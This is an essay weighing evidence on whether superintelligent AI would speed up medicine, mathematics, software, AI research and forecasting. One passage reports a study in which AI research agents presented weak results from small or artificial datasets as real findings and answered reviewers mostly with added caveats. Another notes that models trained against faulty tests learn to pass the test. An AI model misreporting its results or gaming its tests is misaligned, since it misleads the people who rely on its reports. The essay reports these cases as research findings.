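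Even so, discoveries don't help patients until they lead to treatments that pass trials. If trials kept their present average length, a drug that entered Phase 1 on the first day of Amodei's decade would reach the market after the decade had ended. He expects trials to get much shorter, because in his view most of their slowness comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The usual formula for the size of a trial supports him:

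patients per group ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Here d is the drug's average effect and s is the typical variation between patients. Each group needs about 1,600 people if the effect is a tenth of the variation, but only 64 if it is half. A more effective drug therefore needs a much smaller trial, which can recruit enough patients sooner. Amodei thinks the process could take about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well. At that pace, researchers could make several attempts in a decade, applying what they learn from each to the next.

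That is plausible for some diseases. But Amodei's example, the COVID-19 vaccine, could be tested unusually fast because the virus was spreading so quickly that a large trial produced a result in four months. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might be just as effective, but researchers would have to wait years for enough people in the placebo group to become ill. To avoid that wait, they would need an early measurement that reliably predicts the disease, which brings back the problem of predictive validity. Amodei recognises this for ageing. He suggests that lifespan could double to 150, and guesses that the most important requirement might be reliable biological markers of ageing, because each result would otherwise take decades.

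His forecast for cancer goes further than his own extrapolation. He says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which puts us on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and he thinks AI could cut deaths by 95% or more. At 2% a year, a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which laboratories can't speed up.

He doubts that a century of progress would happen in one year because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and new designs for microscopes and laboratories.

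In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty argues that many obstacles in biology are physical and have little to do with computing. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which molecular biologists do constantly, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it, and hundreds of the bacterium's own genes have no known function. McCarty thinks an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner might not be able to do its best work in biology until people have collected much better data.

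He also quotes Sam Rodriques, a biologist whose lab spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. Rodriques expects people to stay involved in experiments until robots can notice things like an oily film on a dish. A better thinker might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if someone had told it about the film.

But McCarty's proposed solutions support Amodei's case. He suggests replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes instead of every 20, shrinking the bacterial genome so that cells copy it faster, and copying DNA without using cells at all. These would speed up experiments, but somebody has to think of them and work out the details. McCarty and Amodei mostly agree about what slows biology down, but disagree about how much a very capable machine could do before the better tools and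 data arrive.

McCarty leaves out clinical trials, which are usually drug developers' main concern. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes about the industry, has argued for years that faster chemistry doesn't address the biggest expense, which is failure in patients. Drugs fail because they act on the wrong target or have unexpected side effects, and often nobody has the data needed to predict the failure. This is a serious objection to programs that only design molecules. It has less force against a machine that understood disease better than people do, but the machine would need some of the missing data to reach that understanding.

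### An AI-designed drug in Phase 3

Recent results from AI in biology give some idea of which stages of research get faster when AI takes over part of the thinking, but none of them tests a superintelligence. The systems were no better than human experts at most of the work, and people chose the goals and ran the clinical trials.

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI program to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to having a drug candidate.

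Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports on a trial of a drug discovered by AI in 71 Chinese patients. Doctors measured how much air the patients could force out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while those on a placebo had lost 20. This is encouraging, since existing drugs only slow the decline. But each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could change the average a lot.

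Insilico Medicine has now started a Phase 3 trial that will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to the company's announcement that the first patient had received a dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Healthy volunteers first took the drug around the beginning of 2022, so on that schedule testing it in people will have taken about eight years. Even if AI saved three years at the start, the whole project would be only about a quarter shorter.

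Other AI-discovered drugs show a similar pattern. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted those that had finished trials by the end of 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate, but in Phase 2 only four of ten had, which is close to normal for so small a sample. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as expected in the body, which chemists have a lot of data on, while Phase 2 tests whether the theory about the disease is right.

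Insilico Medicine also says that rentosertib reduced patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which estimate age from measurements such as the proteins in a blood sample. These are the kind of markers Amodei hopes for. But nobody has yet shown that lowering these scores with a drug makes people live longer.

### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the model designed the experiments, interpreted the results and chose what to try next. The goal was a cheaper recipe for making protein with a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. The new recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the best previous result, and the mixture produced 27% more protein per litre.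 According to R&D World, the new cost was $422 a gram, and the work took six months.

The system tested 36,000 recipes in six rounds, about 6,000 per round, and each round took a month on average. The reactions take hours, so most of each month was spent on other steps, which better organisation might shorten. The large number of tests per round makes it hard to tell how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. The 40% figure compares its recipe with earlier work, not with what human scientists or a simpler program could have done with the same robots.

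OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", which is close to what Kelly argued in 2008. The company tries to make each round of experiments faster and larger. That works well for a recipe that takes hours to test and involves one standard fluorescent protein, but it would help much less with a mouse study that takes a year.

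### Novices with chatbots

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work. This matters for safety because people worry that AI could teach dangerous skills to untrained people. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 people had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

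The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Outside experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This doesn't show that the chatbots were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the chatbot group. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

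Some failures happened because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for the assembly task. More intelligence would help with that, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Other failures probably had more to do with manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the chatbots more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

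The novices also had to judge for themselves whether a chatbot's advice was right, which is hard for anyone new to a subject. In Amodei's scenario, the machine would direct trained technicians and robots that already had most of the manual skills the novices lacked.

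## Mathematics, software and AI research, where experiments are cheap or unnecessary

If experiments are the bottleneck in medicine, better thinking should achieve most in fields that need few of them. Mathematicians rarely need any. Programmers can test most changes in minutes, and AI researchers run their experiments on computers, though the computing time costs money. AI systems already do much of the work in all three fields, so there is some evidence of what happens when thinking becomes plentiful.

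### Hundreds of open problems

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model then solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it replaced the Tier 4 set with a corrected one of 43 problems. In September the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new set. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if 42% of the earlier model's right answers had been marked wrong, its corrected score would still have been under 10%.

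Those problems had known answers, so Epoch could mark them. Open problems are a harder test, and AI companies have overstated their results on them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found published solutions that the owner of a website about Erdős's problems didn't know of, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Epoch has since put together a set of 68 open Erdős problems, and AI has solved two of them within the set's fixed budget.

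On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

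If each group of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. That rate is low, but the number solved is very large, since a mathematician who settled a few dozen open problems would have had a distinguished career. But generations of mathematicians have failed to solve some open problems, while others are open because nobody has tried them. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions and suspect that the model made them up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

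### Who has checked the proofs?

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and it corrected 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he thinks some of the proofs that nobody has put into Lean will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

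A Lean proof doesn't show that a theorem is interesting. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and thought only seven were relevant, and that just one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Mathematicians also have to check that the formal statement and its assumptions match the question they care about, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out.

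Reading is now the slow part. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need 14 years to read them all. Some are also badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem with a sound Lean proof before they understand why it is true, but they learn new methods from a proof only by following it. A more intelligent model than OpenAI's would presumably explain its proofs better, which might remove part of this delay.

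A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to find the solution, and that writing and checking a formal version took another 17. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

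### Are theorems real problems?

Hosu set aside chess and Go as small and pointless exceptions to his view, and he could try to do the same with mathematics, since most theorems have no use outside it, at least at first. For example, engineers already design aircraft with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and a proof about the exact solutions probably won't change that.

But some theorems turn out to matter in practice. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines that pass through it. Hospital CT scanners, which appeared in the 1970s, depend on the same mathematics. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, worked it out independently and learned of Radon's paper years later. Patients didn't benefit from the theorem until somebody recognized how it could be used and somebody else built a machine.

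Other results are useful immediately. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would show that, for many hard problems, no fast method can beat the approximations programmers already have, unless another widely believed conjecture is false. Programmers could then stop looking for one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, found some that cut a language model's training time by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

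If even half of OpenAI's results hold up, they count against premise 1 in mathematics. Some of these problems had been open for decades despite the world's many mathematicians, and a few hours of extra thinking on each was enough to solve them. The results don't show that the same thinking would cure a disease, but the exception to the premise would cover most of mathematics and so would no longer be small.

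### Twice the code

Software is easier to accept as a real problem because people use it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers propose to add to shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

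AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. The researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%, though some of their other methods gave smaller figures. The typical pull request also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into more pieces. The gain was about 44% in codebases started since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, and the researchers regard their results as nearer an upper bound than an industry average.

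The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many code reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI programs reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues didn't measure what the extra code achieved.

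The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an article MIT Sloan published in September 2026.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work behind a release was writing code. If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as often, that share was originally about 36%. Even instant coding would then make releases only 1.56 times as frequent as they were originally. This assumes that each release contains the same amount of code as before, but companies may have put more into each one.

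The other 64% would include deciding what to build, fitting changes together, testing and reviewing. Most of that work is also thinking. People still do it because they don't yet trust AI with it, so a more reliable AI could speed it up. The lost gains are therefore weak evidence for premise 3, which is about things that thought can't replace.

The gap between releases and downloads would be harder to close. If ten companies each release a better calendar app, most people still need only one. People also have limited time to try new software, and an improved app may please its current users without attracting new ones.

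### Computing power or better ideas?

Better thinking would help AI researchers in many ways, but they also need to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, AI systems that did the thinking could keep speeding up research with the chips companies already had, but if it is below 1, they would eventually have to wait for more chips.

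The two economists collected figures on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing for each researcher, the two are probably substitutes. The regression is

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. The result was a σ of 2.58, so computing and labour looked easy to substitute.

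Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ using the number of full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw amount of computing. An idea that improves a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to run some tests at nearly full size, and the largest models had grown enormously. The new estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on this estimate extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

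An invented example shows how the same purchases can lead to opposite answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing halves, the largest models need ten times as much computing, and each company buys ten times as much per researcher.

| | Computing | Full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price | Halves | Rises fivefold |
| Change in amount per researcher | Rises tenfold | None |
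| Apparent relationship with labour | Substitutes | Complements |

Companies bought far more computing once it became cheaper, but they kept buying the same number of experiments even at a much higher price, as if they couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing in another way.

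Full-size experiments are also less of a limit if researchers can learn more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand tests for the price of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model but treat how much small tests reveal as fixed, which assumes that AI would be no better than people at predicting full-size results from small tests. A superintelligence might well be better at it, just as a better materials scientist might need fewer batches.

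*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and examines how well AI labour can replace human labour. In its model, research consists of many complementary tasks, only some of which AI can do. Making AI cheaper gets more work done on those tasks, while making it more capable also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks left to people slow overall progress, a company with a million copies of a limited AI researcher could gain more from a slightly better model than from another million copies.

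### What AI does in AI research now

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. The company had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Amdahl's law makes that unsurprising, because even if Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast.

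Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested which parts of AI research an agent could do alone. They gave an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

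The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

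Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. But the agents finished with hours and more than half of the $3,000 left, so they were held back by poor judgement rather than a shortage of time or money. They didn't see that a line of work was failing and start again. Contrary to premise 2, a machine with better judgement would have achieved more with the same resources.

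Anthropic's own tests suggest this judgement is improving. The company compared how well its models and human researchers made decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

### When better AI builds better AI

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models may speed it up further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

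Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model to a third, which is about a year's progress. With the same chips, a company can then train a model that scores about seven points higher. But ideas get harder to find, so the next threefold improvement takes about three times as much research effort. For it to arrive just as quickly, the seven-point gain has to make research almost three times as productive. A productivity gain of 15% per point, compounded over seven points, is roughly enough.

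The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, after its models had gained 16 points. That is a 9% gain per point, or less than a doubling over seven points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, so the figure may be lower still. At 9% per point, AI speeds up research, but the pace would fall if companies stopped adding people and chips.

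They also expect the 9% to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Shortages of computing or data could still weaken the loop, and the calculation rests on rough estimates throughout. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but less than people imagine. That fits the present figures but may not fit next year's.

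Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think it would come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI might solve famous puzzles and help design new materials while making slow progress in fields where success is harder to define.

### Practice and the missing data

Tom Reed expects those other fields to lag for a long time. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that machines in a data centre could quickly make themselves superintelligent at everything else. Unlike Hosu, he doesn't doubt that a superintelligence would be useful, only that people could build one quickly. He thinks it could still transform the world within 50 years.

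He starts from the claim that people need practice to get good at most things. To him, AI models seem to follow the same rule. They can pass a law exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, and companies now improve them by building a separate training exercise for each weakness. If intelligence were a single quantity that grew with each new model, he would expect fewer of these gaps.

Reed then argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Programmers have left a vast record of their actual work, because code is text. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and notes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a young company). He suggests judging how much this matters by imagining how well AI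 would write code today if the internet had never existed.

Companies could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed argues that they would need to know what success looks like, and that a machine trained against a faulty test would learn to pass the test. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. Hosu had the same worry about selecting machines for their scores. It is usually called Goodhart's law, which gives the essay its title.

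The other obstacle is that some information doesn't exist yet. Customers often find out what they want only when someone offers it to them, and no amount of computing can reveal a preference they haven't formed. Reed concludes that companies will have to use AI throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of it themselves, before AI can become superintelligent at most jobs.

The results in these fields fit his argument fairly well. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where the work is text and computers can check much of it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering but failed at judging whether their research was any good, and a computer can check only the engineering.

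### Can a better learner do without it?

One reply is that the data shortage would matter less if AI researchers made models as sample-efficient as people, or more so. A more sample-efficient learner needs less data to reach a given level of skill, and people need far less than today's models. Reed answers that past progress came mostly from better data, not better learning methods, and that greater efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data.

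But the amount is rarely zero. Someone who has never raised money for a company has read about others who did, has bargained over other things, and knows a good deal about what investors want. Many founders succeed at their first attempt by combining descriptions of fundraising with skills they learned elsewhere, and the internet has plenty of both. Reed is right that current models do this poorly, but a more efficient learner might do it well.

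Another reply is that a machine could learn on the job, as new employees do. It would not have to know how to run a restaurant before it started, as long as it learned much faster than a person. Reed doubts that researchers could design such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He says evolution had such a range when it produced the human brain.

Evolution is a better example for his opponents. It shaped the human brain on problems such as finding food, raising children and getting on with neighbours, yet people can now learn algebra and fly planes. A way of learning that develops on one set of problems can therefore work on very different ones. Researchers could also test a new learning method by leaving whole subjects out of its training and measuring how fast it then learned them. Cunningham and colleagues think it is plausible that AI would be slow to make this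 kind of breakthrough. But they also suggest that a system built only to score well on tests might find a highly efficient way to learn, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

Even if AI needs practice in the real world, it might not need it for long. A saleswoman who closes ten large deals a year learns from ten results, but a thousand copies of a program doing the same job could learn from ten thousand, if their customers agreed to share the data and each copy could pass on what it learned. This would work well for jobs with quick results, such as selling software or answering complaints. It would help much less with deciding where to build a factory, because every copy would have to wait years to find out whether its decision was right.

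## Forecasting and persuasion: are people already near the limit?

According to premise 4, many serious problems are partly like a coin toss, and people already do about as well on them as any mind could.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a version of this premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. Machines easily beat people at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, but they think few important tasks are like that. On many other tasks, they expect a high irreducible error, which is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information anyone can get. They think human performance is "essentially near that limit".

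They then make two testable predictions. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They are most confident about "teams of humans", especially "if augmented with simple automated tools". They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that neither prediction is perfectly precise. People are often overconfident when they forecast and impatient when they argue, and it isn't clear whether an AI that won only by avoiding these faults would have meaningfully outperformed them.

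### The best possible score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always right gets 0.

If an event really has probability p, a forecaster who says f can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

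Here p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the error added by getting the probability wrong. When an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected error of 0.21. One who says 60% has an expected error of 0.22, which is only 5% worse. On such a question, a superintelligence would do just slightly better than a person whose forecast was ten percentage points off.

But a forecast of 70% may reflect the forecaster's limited knowledge rather than a limit on how predictable the event is. Suppose forecasters give the governing party a 70% chance of winning each of 100 elections. Suppose also that local polls, which none of them has read, would separate these into 72 elections where the party's chance is 95% and 28 where it is 5%. A forecaster who read the polls could expect an average score of about 0.05 instead of 0.21 on the same elections.

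Premise 4 therefore depends on how much of our uncertainty comes from chance and how much from our own ignorance. A good record doesn't settle this, because the forecasters who hadn't read the polls would find that their 70% predictions came true about 70% of the time, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that they could do no better.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's program found information that few people would have looked for. To answer questions in a recent tournament, the program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster says a program can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour, and now thinks judgement matters less than it seems, because people often use it when a proper analysis would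 take too long. If so, some of the uncertainty that looks irreducible could be removed with enough work.

### Pinball, weather and school grades

Chaotic systems are the clearest case of uncertainty that no amount of research would remove. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos would limit any mind, however intelligent. In a related essay he described a pinball bouncing between three round pins. Any error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error that starts at the width of an atom grows to the width of a pin after 12 bounces.

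Chaos rules out only some predictions. Nobody could say where a pinball will be after 20 bounces, but anyone who has watched enough games can estimate how long a ball usually stays in play. A player can also use the flippers to correct the ball's course long before the twelfth bounce. A machine with good cameras and quick flippers might play far better than any person without predicting further ahead than physics allows.

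It can also be hard to tell where the limit is. Since the 1960s, when Edward Lorenz studied how errors grow in the atmosphere, meteorologists have generally thought that day-to-day weather forecasts become useless after about two weeks. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested this in 2025 with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of weather records. They adjusted the model's starting conditions until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

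Nobody could have made those forecasts in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the adjustments. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, its error fell by 21% at most, so many of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig also found in 2023 that small errors grow much too slowly in a model of this type, which would make the weather look more predictable than it is. The true limit may be longer than two weeks, but we can't tell from this experiment how much longer.

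Human lives seem hard to predict too. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American children at age 15, such as their school grades and whether their family had been evicted. The data covered 4,242 families and included almost 13,000 variables, collected between each child's birth and age nine. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. They did little better than a simple formula with four variables.

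This is good evidence that clever methods can't get much out of that survey, but weaker evidence about what anyone could know, since a few thousand families is a small sample for so many variables and a questionnaire misses a lot. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the predictions had failed. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. For example, a survey of a nine-year-old's family can't record that her mother's factory will close four years later, although someone who knew the company's finances might have predicted it.

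### Programs against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that come close to Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions. It combines the forecasts of ten of the best AI programs, or bots, and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

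100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table gives the bots' average scores, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
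| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, the Pros still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

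So far, the forecasting prediction has held. AI has caught up with a team of trained people but hasn't meaningfully outperformed it. The tournaments aren't a perfect test, because they cover much more than geopolitics. Metaculus's example of a typical question from the spring tournament is how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. That tournament also had only 99 questions that both teams answered, so the bots could really have been almost five points worse or more than two points better.

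AI has done better against individuals. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, its forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer 2026 cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won on 5 September, the first AI win in a seasonal cup, and that other bots came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. But the cup doesn't attract all of the best human forecasters, luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident about teams than about individuals.

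The evidence from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuous test, is harder to interpret. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with people who are no longer taking part. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to object, but the institute also says the comparison gets less reliable with time.

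ForecastBench also takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet implies a probability. Forecasters can see the price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August with the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none had beaten it, and 442 had done worse. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most forecasters, so a high rank on these questions isn't strong evidence of good judgement.

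### A ceiling or a crossing point?

If people and machines tie, both may be close to the limit, as premise 4 implies, or the machines may be passing the human level on their way up. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers the forecasting prediction a great test case for this reason. If AI stops improving once it matches the best people, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. In July 2026, he expected two more years to settle the question. The bots' score has hardly moved since the spring, but one season is too short to show that they have reached a limit.

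Past results from human forecasters give reason for caution about where the limit is. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Treating the regular forecasters' results as the limit would have badly underestimated how well people can forecast.

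On the other side, a 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. If hundreds of people with money at stake can barely improve on a formula, perhaps the formula is already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* answers that these are percentages of the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) and so are easy to misread.

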